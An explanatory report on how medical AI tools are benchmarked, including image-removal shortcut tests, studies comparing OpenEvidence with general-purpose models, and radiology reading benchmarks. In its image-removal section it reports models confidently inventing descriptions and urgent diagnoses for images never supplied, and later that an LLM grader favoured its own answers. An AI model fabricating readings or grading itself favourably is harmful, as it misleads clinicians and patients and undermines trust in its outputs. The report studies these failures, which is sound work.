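The 175 questions are stronger evidence of shortcuts, since their text gives almost nothing to reason from. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to exactly 20% once all four had been replaced, so it had probably been relying on clues in the original set of options. With the image, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out. Shuffling the order of the options had smaller effects, lowering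 GPT-5's score by six points without the image and raising it by almost five with the image. On 175 questions, changes of that size could be due to chance.

In another test, the team replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5 fell from 83% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81% to 48%, o3 from 77% to 53% and o4-mini from 72% to 38%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. The scores also stayed well above 20%, so the models were getting some information from the images.

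GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer when the image was missing, which is what a hospital would want if a scan failed to load. The benchmark gives no credit for refusals, so GPT-4o came last even though it was the most cautious model.

Asadi and colleagues repeated the image-removal test on three newer models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average without images. Gemini 3 Pro may have relied less on shortcuts than that average suggests. Later in the study, the team listed how many questions each model got right without images, and those counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept just under half its score on two of the medical benchmarks.

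The same team then trained a small language model that cannot take images. They used the public training questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark with about 696,000 questions, and removed the X-rays. On unseen test questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it never saw an X-ray, it must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. A company could, in good faith, train an X-ray model on such a benchmark and get a record score even if the model doesn't use the images.

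Models that describe missing images also pose a direct danger to patients, because if an upload fails on a ward, the output may look just like a real reading. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images they had never supplied, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. With the instructions that researchers commonly add in such tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Asked repeatedly about missing images, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed urgent conditions, including melanoma and a type of heart attack.

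*Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether multimodal models could judge how well medical images line up. The most recent models did well in most set-ups, which suggests that they can use visual information. But a buyer needs to know that a benchmark's questions can't be answered without the images before treating its score as evidence about image reading.

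### Exams and real work

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues argued in NEJM AI in 2025 that licensing-exam benchmarks are a distraction. A licensing exam is a proxy for clinical skill. A person who passes one has usually also spent years with patients, learning to take a history and notice what is missing from a chart. A language model can pass without that experience, so its score doesn't mean the same thing. In an interview in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji said that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how well even real doctors perform.

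Raji worries most that exam scores created the optimism now leading hospitals to try these systems on patients. The article cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data, and very few tested tasks such as writing prescriptions or summarizing conversations. The exams also reflect what physicians know, so they poorly represent the work of nurses and other staff.

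Raji argues convincingly that an exam score doesn't prove a model is ready. A hospital can still use the exams to rule out weak models, because a model that fails them probably lacks knowledge it would need in practice. But leading models now score above 99%, so the exams no longer rule out any likely candidates.

Models score much lower on real clinical text than on medical exams. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports on BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham that uses health records, case reports and consultations. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8%. The gap is hard to interpret without knowing how physicians would do on the same tasks.

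A badly matched test can also make a tool look worse than it is. A 2026 study in Nature Health found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. Kucharski reports that a member of OpenAI's health team objected that the researchers had made the model choose from fixed options after a single message. About 85% of the disputed cases also came from one clinical scenario. When OpenAI let the model reply freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the disputed cases. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but a group at Macquarie University reached a similar conclusion about the format. Neither version of the test settles how safe the product is, because asking for more information is not the same as sending a patient to hospital.

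Chen and colleagues' 2026 audit of 56 benchmarks suggests that poor matching is common. Their checklist, MedCheck, has 46 criteria that follow a benchmark from design to maintenance. A language model drafted each benchmark's scores on these criteria from its public documents, and three researchers then corrected them. The audit appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

| Weakness | Benchmarks out of 56 |
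|---|---|
| No test of how well a model handles uncertainty | 51 |
| No test of whether small changes to the input alter the answer | 50 |
| No clear plan for maintenance | 45 |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 |
| No safety or fairness in the design | 25 |
| A single measure, such as accuracy | 19 |

Only 21 of the 56 benchmarks used highly realistic clinical scenarios. Scoring them involved judgment, and some of the 46 criteria matter more than others. For instance, half of the benchmarks didn't follow any formal medical coding standard, but that would hardly matter in a test of messages to patients. A benchmark could meet all 46 criteria and still test the wrong task for a particular hospital.

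### Accuracy and harm

Unlike NOHARM, most benchmarks count every wrong answer equally, so two tools with the same accuracy can differ greatly in the harm they do.

Wind and colleagues built the RadSaFE-200 benchmark to measure this difference. It has 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. The team counted choosing one of these options as a high-risk error. They also asked each model each question repeatedly. If a model made a high-risk error and kept giving nearly the same answer, they called this dangerous overconfidence.

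The study tested 34 models in six set-ups. In two of them, the models received short explanations written by clinicians who knew the right answer. A hospital can't get that kind of help, so these two set-ups show roughly the best results that models could reach with good evidence. The figures are averages over all 34 models.

| Set-up | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
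| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Clinicians' evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Clinicians' evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Among the four realistic set-ups, a buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose several rounds of search. But a single search had lower rates of high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence. The difference in high-risk errors was small, between one and two questions out of 200. The difference in overconfidence was nearly five questions, enough to erase the improvement that a single search had made over the question alone.

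Accuracy and safety still moved together when the changes were large. The clinicians' evidence greatly improved both, and all 34 models became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors with it. So accuracy is a reasonable guide to safety when one tool is far ahead, but when two tools are only a few points apart, the more accurate one can be less safe.

Wind and colleagues attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the set-up and 8% to the family of models, such as Llama or Qwen. Much of the 45% probably comes from the two set-ups with clinicians' evidence. All the models were also ones that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the result might differ for the leading commercial models.

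Sending a doctor only the answers that change when a question is repeated would not be a good way for a hospital to catch these models' dangerous errors. On a scale where 100% means the same answer every time, the models averaged 94.9% when they were right and 87.8% when they made a high-risk error with no outside evidence.

### Grading free-text answers

Many researchers, including MedHELM's developers, use a language model to grade free-text answers. This LLM judge receives the original request, the answer, a scoring guide and sometimes an expert's answer for comparison. Using an LLM judge costs far less than paying doctors to read thousands of answers.

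Bedi and colleagues averaged the grades of MedHELM's three judges and compared the averages with clinicians' grades. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and close to 0 when their grades are unrelated. It was 0.47 between the judges and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

These figures support using LLM judges as a cheap substitute, since they agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, but both values are low. If 0.43 describes the reliability of a single clinician's grades, more than half of the variation in those grades comes from something other than the quality of the answers. Averaging the grades of three clinicians would raise the reliability to about 0.69, and averaging five would raise it to about 0.79. A hospital that asks one doctor to compare two products on a handful of notes is therefore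 relying on a weaker test than it may think.

Averaging only removes errors that differ from judge to judge. If all the judges give long answers higher scores, adding more judges won't correct this. Wind and colleagues found shared errors when they had groups of three models vote on the radiology questions. Without outside evidence, all three models chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions.

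The scoring guide can introduce bias. HealthBench, a benchmark created by OpenAI, has a language model check each answer against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. OpenEvidence complained that one of its answers scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. The company had done badly on the test and picked the example itself, but Kucharski reports that peer reviewers of the Nature Medicine study had a related concern. They warned that the benchmark, its scoring rules and the models it tested had partly common origins. A company's model may do well on that company's benchmark because the same people decided what a good answer looks like.

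### Proposed repairs

Benchmark makers can deal with saturation by writing harder cases and stating which models their test can't distinguish. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* does this for 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, but the results don't separate it from the next four models, which scored between 68.5 and 71.1. A buyer can treat the top five as tied, but still doesn't know whether the 900 cases resemble the hospital's own patients.

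Keeping a benchmark's questions private reduces contamination, and Asadi and colleagues want more benchmarks to do this or to replace their questions regularly. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and anyone who tests a company's model through its online service has to send the company the questions. Another approach is dynamic red-teaming, in which testers keep changing their prompts to find failures. MCML (2026), a German machine-learning center, describes research in Nature Health that used this method to find weaknesses fixed tests can miss. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often an ordinary user would run into it.

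To deal with shortcuts, Asadi and colleagues propose running every multimodal test a second time without the images. Their method, B-Clean, then deletes each question that any of the compared models got right without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks and changed the order of the models on two, although Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Such low scores are partly due to the method, because it keeps the questions on which guessing from the text leads to a wrong answer. The cleaned scores are useful for comparing the tested models with one another, but they don't measure how well any of them reads images.

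Newer benchmarks are designed to test more of a doctor's work. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists nine of them in its supplement. One of these, SCT-Bench, has 750 questions that give a new piece of information about a patient and ask how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. Answers are scored against the spread of opinion in a panel of experts, so an uncertain answer can earn credit when the experts are unsure. According to the supplement, a model with near-perfect exam scores may still do poorly on SCT-Bench. But the test doesn't require the model to find the new information, which on a ward is often harder than interpreting it.

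PhysicianBench tests agents, which are models that can take a series of actions by themselves, on 100 tasks in a simulated health-record system. The tasks are adapted from real requests for specialist advice, and an agent uses the system's tools an average of 27 times per task. The developers check the work at 670 points, covering the information the agent retrieves, its reasoning, the actions it takes and what it writes in the record. This can expose an agent that orders the right drug without first looking up the patient's kidney function, which a check of the final order would miss. It could also penalize an agent that reaches a good result in a way the developers didn't expect. The records come from Stanford, as do the cases in NOHARM, so good results on both wouldn't show how well an agent works with another hospital's records.

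None of the nine benchmarks measures what clinicians do with the output. OpenEvidence makes the same point about its own record scores, noting that doctors use such tools to aid their judgment and that a good answer is one that helps them make better decisions. The comment's supplement lists eight studies that compared AI with physicians, most of them using written cases or actors as patients. In one, published in Science, OpenAI's o1 beat physicians by 97% to 74% on diagnostic reasoning. When the researchers used 76 real emergency cases, its lead was smaller, at 67.1% to 55.3%. Those cases were text only, and o1 worked without a doctor.

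## Do assistants built for clinicians answer medical questions better than general-purpose models?

Neither kind of tool is clearly better overall. In June 2026 two research teams compared OpenEvidence with leading general-purpose models. Both used real questions from clinicians and had physicians grade the answers blind. One team found that the general-purpose models did better, and the other found that OpenEvidence did. The difference seems to come more from how the teams obtained and graded the answers than from the questions.

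### The study that favored general-purpose models

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues posted a first version of their study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in December 2025. It tested older models and included no real queries. The version that Nature Medicine published on June 12, 2026, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. UpToDate is a medical reference work that many hospitals subscribe to.

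All three general-purpose models beat both assistants on 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 HealthBench prompts, and GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score. These results are limited evidence, partly because the models may have trained on the questions and partly because the team tested the systems months apart. According to the *Peer Review File* released with the paper, the team put these questions to OpenEvidence in September 2025 and to UpToDate that November, but tested the general-purpose models in February 2026.

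The better evidence comes from 100 queries that clinicians at the hospital group NYU Langone had typed into its private GPT service during routine care. In February 2026, the team ran them through every tool and, as a baseline, Google's AI Overview, the free summary shown with ordinary search results. Three of twelve US physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and could add notes. The team later sorted 101 notes on low-scoring answers by type of error, and a note could count under several types.

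| Tool | Average score | Refused to answer | Notes on incomplete answers | Notes on missing safety-critical information | Notes on disorganized answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 15 | 12 | 13 |
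| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 8 | 3 | 1 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical assistants, and Google's free summary did about as well as the clinical assistants. The physicians agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.10 to 0.20. Most disagreements were of a single point, and they largely averaged out because each physician scored about 150 answers.

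The tools didn't differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented content. OpenEvidence had the lowest score for clarity, 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues suggested that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". The notes only partly support this. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganized answers, but it also received 12 about missing safety-critical information, more than the three general-purpose models combined. If its overall score is a plain average of the four measures, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below Claude's overall score of 3.52.

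UpToDate refused to answer nearly one in five queries. Refusing can be the safe choice when there is little evidence, but a doctor who gets no answer will probably ask another tool.

### The study that favored OpenEvidence

Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026. A language model lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy. In each comparison, a physician saw two unlabeled answers to a question from their own specialty and chose the better one on five measures, or called them about equal. In total, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions. Most of these physicians also compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions.

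The main result is the win difference, the share of comparisons a tool won minus the share it lost. It ranges from −100 to 100 percentage points, and 0 means equal wins and losses. The table gives OpenEvidence's win difference against the three general-purpose models.

| Measure | Real queries, text only | Real queries, counting only "much better" | Real queries, citations shown | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
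| Accuracy | 24.7 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 14.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 19.9 | 46.2 | 24.7 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 19.0 | 59.3 | 27.6 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 17.3 | 51.6 | 18.8 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 11.8 | 59.7 | 25.3 |

OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on accuracy measures how much more often physicians preferred its answers, not how much more often it was right. Against GPT-5.5, physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and they rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%. GPT-5.5 was the weakest of the three rivals, so including it raised OpenEvidence's average lead.

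OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis, on source quality, is hard to interpret. That analysis covered the two-thirds of physicians who saw no citations and had to judge the sources by the guidelines or trials each answer named. OpenEvidence's lead was much larger among the other third, who saw the citations. Its references may be better, but Feng and colleagues warn that citation style can also reveal which tool wrote an answer.

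Longer answers tended to get better ratings, which hurt GPT-5.5 because it gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter. Its accuracy lead was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 points among those without one, so familiarity doesn't explain its win either.

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Its emails began on June 16, four days after the Nature Medicine paper came out. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished the survey. But none of the authors works for OpenEvidence. Jean Feng fixed the analysis plan in advance with two colleagues and ran the analysis without knowing which tool was which. The team has published the questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can check them. *The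 Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favor their own medical answers, has already put all 620 questions to eight models.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Study that favored general-purpose models | Study that favored OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 from NYU Langone's private GPT service | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Other questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
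| Graders of real questions | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Graders of HealthBench answers | Three general-purpose models | Physicians |
| Scoring of real questions | One answer at a time, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Measures | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
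| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version | September 2025 for benchmarks, February 2026 for real questions | June 2026 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, through the website | Through a programming interface (API) |
| Funding and interests | OpenEvidence alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest, and the authors say they disclosed relevant interests | OpenEvidence helped plan the study, recruited the graders and paid them |

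In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of tool that performed better. This could bias the result, because doctors learn what a tool is good at and use it for those questions. If they use OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and GPT to think through a complicated case, each set of questions will suit the tool it came from. Users may also learn to phrase questions to suit the tool they know.

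The source of the real questions does not fully explain why the two studies disagree, because they also disagree on HealthBench, which both teams used and whose questions came from neither group of users. OpenEvidence did worse than the general-purpose models on HealthBench in one study and better in the other.

The source of the questions may still explain part of OpenEvidence's lead in Feng's study. Averaged over the five measures, the lead was about 30 points on questions from OpenEvidence's own users and about 22 on HealthBench. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the 30-point lead came from the choice of questions, although with only 187 HealthBench questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

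Newer general-purpose models can't explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It came first on the NYU queries, well ahead of OpenEvidence. Four months later, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to Gemini for accuracy in 40.6% of comparisons, and OpenEvidence also beat Gemini on the other measures. Either OpenEvidence had improved a lot by June, or the studies reached different results because they used different methods.

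One likely cause is that the teams collected OpenEvidence's answers differently. The NYU team had no API and used the website. Feng and colleagues used an API because copying text from the website can spoil the formatting or cut an answer short, and they displayed every answer in the same style. If copying damaged the answers in the NYU study, that would help explain why OpenEvidence did worst on clarity. But if doctors find its pages hard to read, the uniform display in Feng's study hid a real fault. A hospital can look into this by having its doctors use the product.

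The results also depend on what each study measured. Clarity counted for a quarter of the marks in the NYU study, while Feng's study didn't measure it separately but had two measures for sources. On factual accuracy alone, the two studies' results are closer than the headlines suggest. Vishwanath and colleagues described OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to its rivals', and Feng and colleagues found a lead that shrinks to under ten points when only "much better" ratings count. The studies do contradict each other on completeness, a common complaint about OpenEvidence in one and a clear strength in the other.

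The use of language models as graders is another possible cause of the HealthBench result. Feng and colleagues had their three general-purpose models repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and the three models' combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking. Still, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence best, as the physicians had, so grader bias probably isn't enough to explain why OpenEvidence lost in the other study. However, the graders in that study applied HealthBench's scoring criteria rather than comparing answers directly.

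These causes are hard to separate without applying each study's method to the other's questions, and only Feng's questions are public. The products have also changed. OpenEvidence released three new models for everyday use in September, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

### The companies' objections and the peer review

OpenEvidence, valued at $17 billion according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, publicly attacked the Nature Medicine paper. It alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction and an apology, Spichak reports. OpenEvidence says the researchers had asked for access to its API to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, a co-author, replied that the team stands by its results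 and disclosed relevant interests as the rules require.

Kucharski notes that parts of this charge concern private events that outsiders can't check. Even if the company's account is right, graders who didn't know which tool they were scoring would have limited the effect of any bias on the real-query scores. But blinding would not prevent bias in the choice of questions.

OpenEvidence also complained that the first submission relied only on MedQA and HealthBench, and that the team added the real queries after reviewers objected. The *Peer Review File* confirms this, but the complaint is a weak objection to the published paper. One reviewer had called the original design circular because OpenAI made the benchmark, the only grader and one of the leading models. The editor then asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians. The team added one, replaced the single grader with models from three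 companies, and agreed to treat the physicians' scores as the main evidence. The NYU queries had never been public, so the charge that rivals had already seen the questions doesn't apply to them.

The same reviewer was still uneasy about using language models to grade answers, and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The reviewer also suggested matching the answers' length or format, but the authors declined because they considered formatting part of what a clinician gets from a product. They did remove a prediction that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become artificial, and they limited their conclusion about the value of specialization to "particular tasks".

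UpToDate made more modest criticisms: the sample was small, others couldn't reproduce the test, and there was no rigorous clinical standard to compare answers with. The second point is fair, because the team published its scoring guide and sample questions but not the full set. The third applies equally to Feng's study, in which physicians also judged the answers by their own opinion.

### What clinicians prefer for different queries

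MedArena, where clinicians compare two answers to their own questions, helps explain why the winner can depend on the measures chosen. Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues report in *MedArena* that 357 clinicians had given 1,571 preferences on 12 models by November 2025. About a third of the clinicians' queries were requests for medical facts or evidence, another third were about treatment and guidelines, and a fifth were clinical cases. The rest included messages to patients and paperwork.

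Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their choices, which varied by type of query. For documentation and practical information, such as note templates and billing, 75% of the reasons were about depth and detail. For communication with patients, 60% were about clear presentation. These percentages are based on small numbers, but they fit with ordinary experience, since a long answer that suits an insurance appeal may be useless to a frightened patient.

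In MedArena, references made up only about 10% of the reasons for preferring an answer, and having citations didn't significantly improve a model's chance of winning. This seems to conflict with Feng's study, where OpenEvidence's lead grew when physicians could see citations. But MedArena recorded only whether an answer had citations, not how good they were. It also left out OpenEvidence and Doximity's assistant because it couldn't connect to them through an API, so it gives no direct evidence about clinical assistants.

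Raters can also prefer an answer for its style. Bold text raised a model's chance of winning in MedArena, and raters can choose a persuasive wrong answer over a dull correct one. Ghassemi told Spichak that clinicians' preference for general-purpose models in the NYU study was unsurprising because those models are more fluent and conversational. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, gets better answers from OpenEvidence, partly because it has a layout designed for clinicians and gives references. But he thinks it would be "crazy" to follow all its recommendations for every patient.

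### How literature search can help or harm an answer

The main selling point of clinical assistants is that they search the medical literature. Both teams turned on web search for the general-purpose models, so the studies compared a specialized search of medical sources with a search of the open web, rather than search with no search. The results also reflect all the other differences between the products.

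Suppose a doctor asks if oral fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is safe in pregnancy. An assistant has to turn the question into a search, choose the most relevant passages and write an answer from them. If it finds current guidance, it can correct outdated information from the language model's training, and the doctor can open the source to check. Licensing journals helps because it gives the assistant the full text, while an abstract may leave out the dose or the type of patient. OpenEvidence has a deal with JAMA and, according to Contrary Research, has had one with the New England Journal of Medicine since February 2025.

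Each step can also go wrong. The search may return a trial that excluded pregnant women, or an old guideline that a newer one contradicts. The model may then misread a good source, for example by confusing a single dose with a course of treatment. A citation makes such an error look more trustworthy, and a doctor in a hurry may not open the link. Irrelevant material also does harm, as the distracting sentence did in the RadSaFE-200 radiology tests.

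UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study that found such failures in OpenEvidence's answers about medications, including a dangerously high dose and misread research. These errors are a warning for anyone who uses the tool for simple dose lookups, the kind of question Rodman sends to it.

Searching the literature can't turn up evidence that nobody has published. Contrary Research says OpenEvidence gives no response when research is inconclusive, but OpenEvidence declined to answer only 1–3% of the NYU queries. Another approach is to look for an answer in patient data. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) compared OpenEvidence and general-purpose models with ChatRWD, which turns a question into code for searching patient records. A hospital could use such a tool when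 no published study answers a question, but treatment records can mislead because doctors often give different drugs to sicker patients.

### Are general models structurally unfit for medicine?

Some researchers think the whole comparison is misguided because a general-purpose model can't be safe enough for medicine, however well it scores. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, offers a formal version of this argument and proposes many small AI modules instead, each built for one clinical task. It rests on three claims:

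- Medical errors are extremely costly, and a model that does more tasks has more chances to make them.
- Medical data are scarce and varied, so training on many tasks at once adds noise.
- Clinicians need to understand a model's output, which gets harder as the model becomes larger and broader.

Wasi defines a general model's risk as T × (1 − P) × C, where T is the number of tasks, P is the model's accuracy and C is the severity of an error. A specialized model does one task, so its risk is (1 − P) × C. Wasi argues that as errors become more severe, the general model's risk grows without limit compared with the specialized model's.

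That conclusion doesn't follow. C appears in both formulas, so it cancels out when one risk is divided by the other. The factor T comes from comparing one model that does many tasks with another that does only one. If a hospital does ten tasks once each, a general model that is 95% accurate on each task would make an average of 0.5 errors, and so would ten specialized models with the same accuracy. A specialized model is safer only if it is more accurate at its task, which Wasi assumes and a hospital would need to test.

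The claim about noise has a similar problem. Wasi sums the variance, or spread, of each task's data and the covariances between tasks, and says that negative covariances make the total worse, but they make it smaller.

Wasi also gives examples of specialized models that did better than general ones. A model trained on neurosurgical figures and captions had the right match among its top five choices 48.84% of the time, compared with 18.03% for a general image-and-text model. A small medical model beat GPT-3.5 by 12% on licensing exams, but GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current general-purpose models, so the result provides little evidence about them.

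The June 2026 results are evidence against the claim that general models are structurally unfit. In one study, physicians rated three of them above two clinical assistants. Even in the other, physicians often rated a general-purpose model's answer as accurate as OpenEvidence's. But neither study tested the kind of specialized tool that Wasi recommends. As a Nature Medicine reviewer pointed out, OpenEvidence and UpToDate are general tools within medicine, because they answer questions from every specialty. By Wasi's formula, they would have the same problem as GPT. Feng and colleagues conclude more modestly from OpenEvidence's win that careful engineering for one group of users can improve the answers those users get.

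## Which kinds of AI are most reliable at reading medical images?

For a single well-defined finding, such as bleeding on a head CT, a classifier built for that finding still has the best evidence. General-purpose multimodal models do well on ordinary photographs, can answer questions that no classifier covers, and are improving quickly. Models with extra medical training perform best on some kinds of image but much worse than other models on others. Few studies have tested a device cleared by regulators and a current general-purpose model on the same scans, so most comparisons are indirect.

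### How a classifier and a multimodal model read a scan

A classifier has a fixed list of outputs. A bleeding detector typically calculates a score for each scan and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but causes more false alarms. The detector will not flag a brain tumor on the same scan if nobody trained it to find tumors.

A multimodal model writes text, so it can mention a tumor, but a written yes or no has no threshold to adjust. In *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026), three models reviewed 10,675 chest X-rays and answered 1 for each one where they detected a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest. Answers like these give each model only one sensitivity and one specificity. A hospital that wants fewer misses can reword the prompt, but it can't know in advance how many extra false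 alarms that will cause.

In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) add that a classifier gives the same output whenever it receives the same scan, whereas a language model generates words by probability. Developers can turn off most of this randomness in the model's settings.

CT scans are a further problem for many multimodal models, which accept only flat images. A scan is a stack of slices, which a classifier can process as one block. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google adapted its open medical model, MedGemma, to CT. Software passes the model at most 85 evenly spaced slices and converts the scanner's density values into three color channels, one of which highlights fresh blood in the brain. From a stack of 240 slices, the model receives about one in three, so nearly a third of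 the time it would miss an abnormality that shows on only two neighboring slices. The team also had to query the model separately for each of 18 conditions on a chest CT, while a dedicated CT classifier can check for all of them in one pass.

### RadLE 2.0 and the value of "I don't know"

Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, is a benchmark of difficult cases from Ashoka University in India. Its second version, from 2026, compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. A different model led on each of three measures, as The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports:

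- Claude Fable 5 led on the main score, which combines accuracy with stated confidence. It got 758 of a possible 2,000 points, and the radiologists got 988.7.
- Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists.
- Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, was best at handing cases over. This measure combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

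For each case, a model gives a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Full points are presumably 10 per case, since 200 cases are worth 2,000. If a model has a probability p of being right, a fully confident answer earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points, which is above zero only if p is above 50%. Such an answer gains 4 points on average when p is 70% and loses 2 when p is 40%.

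Under these rules, a less accurate model can win easily. Here are two invented models that always state full confidence when they answer:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy over all cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 |
| Model B | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% | 700 |

In a hospital, a wrong answer often does more harm than a right answer does good. If the harm is four times as large as the benefit, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. The general rule is to answer when p > L / (G + L), where p is the chance of being right, G is the gain from a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one. When a model abstains, a radiologist has to read the scan without help, so a model that abstained on every case would be useless even though it made no mistakes.

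The scoring may also reward overstated confidence. If lower confidence ratings put fewer points at stake, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn an average of 2 points at full confidence and only 1 at half confidence. A model would therefore score best by reporting full confidence whenever its answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Its ratings would then not distinguish 60% from 95% certainty, a difference a doctor would want to know about.

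Several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the models with medical training attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Several leading commercial models also misdiagnosed many cases with high confidence. A radiologist who checked only the readings marked as uncertain would miss these errors.

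RadLE 2.0 compared language models with one another and with people, so it can't show whether any of the models would outperform a classifier on the task the classifier was built for.

### Head CT and the missing comparison

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 review, pooled 51 studies of dedicated bleeding detectors and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. Sensitivity was almost the same on public and private datasets. But two of the three cleared classifiers in Stockholm caught less than two thirds of the bleeds, so a hospital can't assume that every product will match these averages.

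The evidence on general-purpose models is much more limited. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and trained classifiers on the same slices, and the classifiers caught far more bleeds. But the classifiers were research models rather than cleared products, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is obsolete. *Where Are We Now?* compared three other old models with a medical student on 400 images, half of them normal. Neither study shows how a current general-purpose model compares with a device an emergency department could buy.

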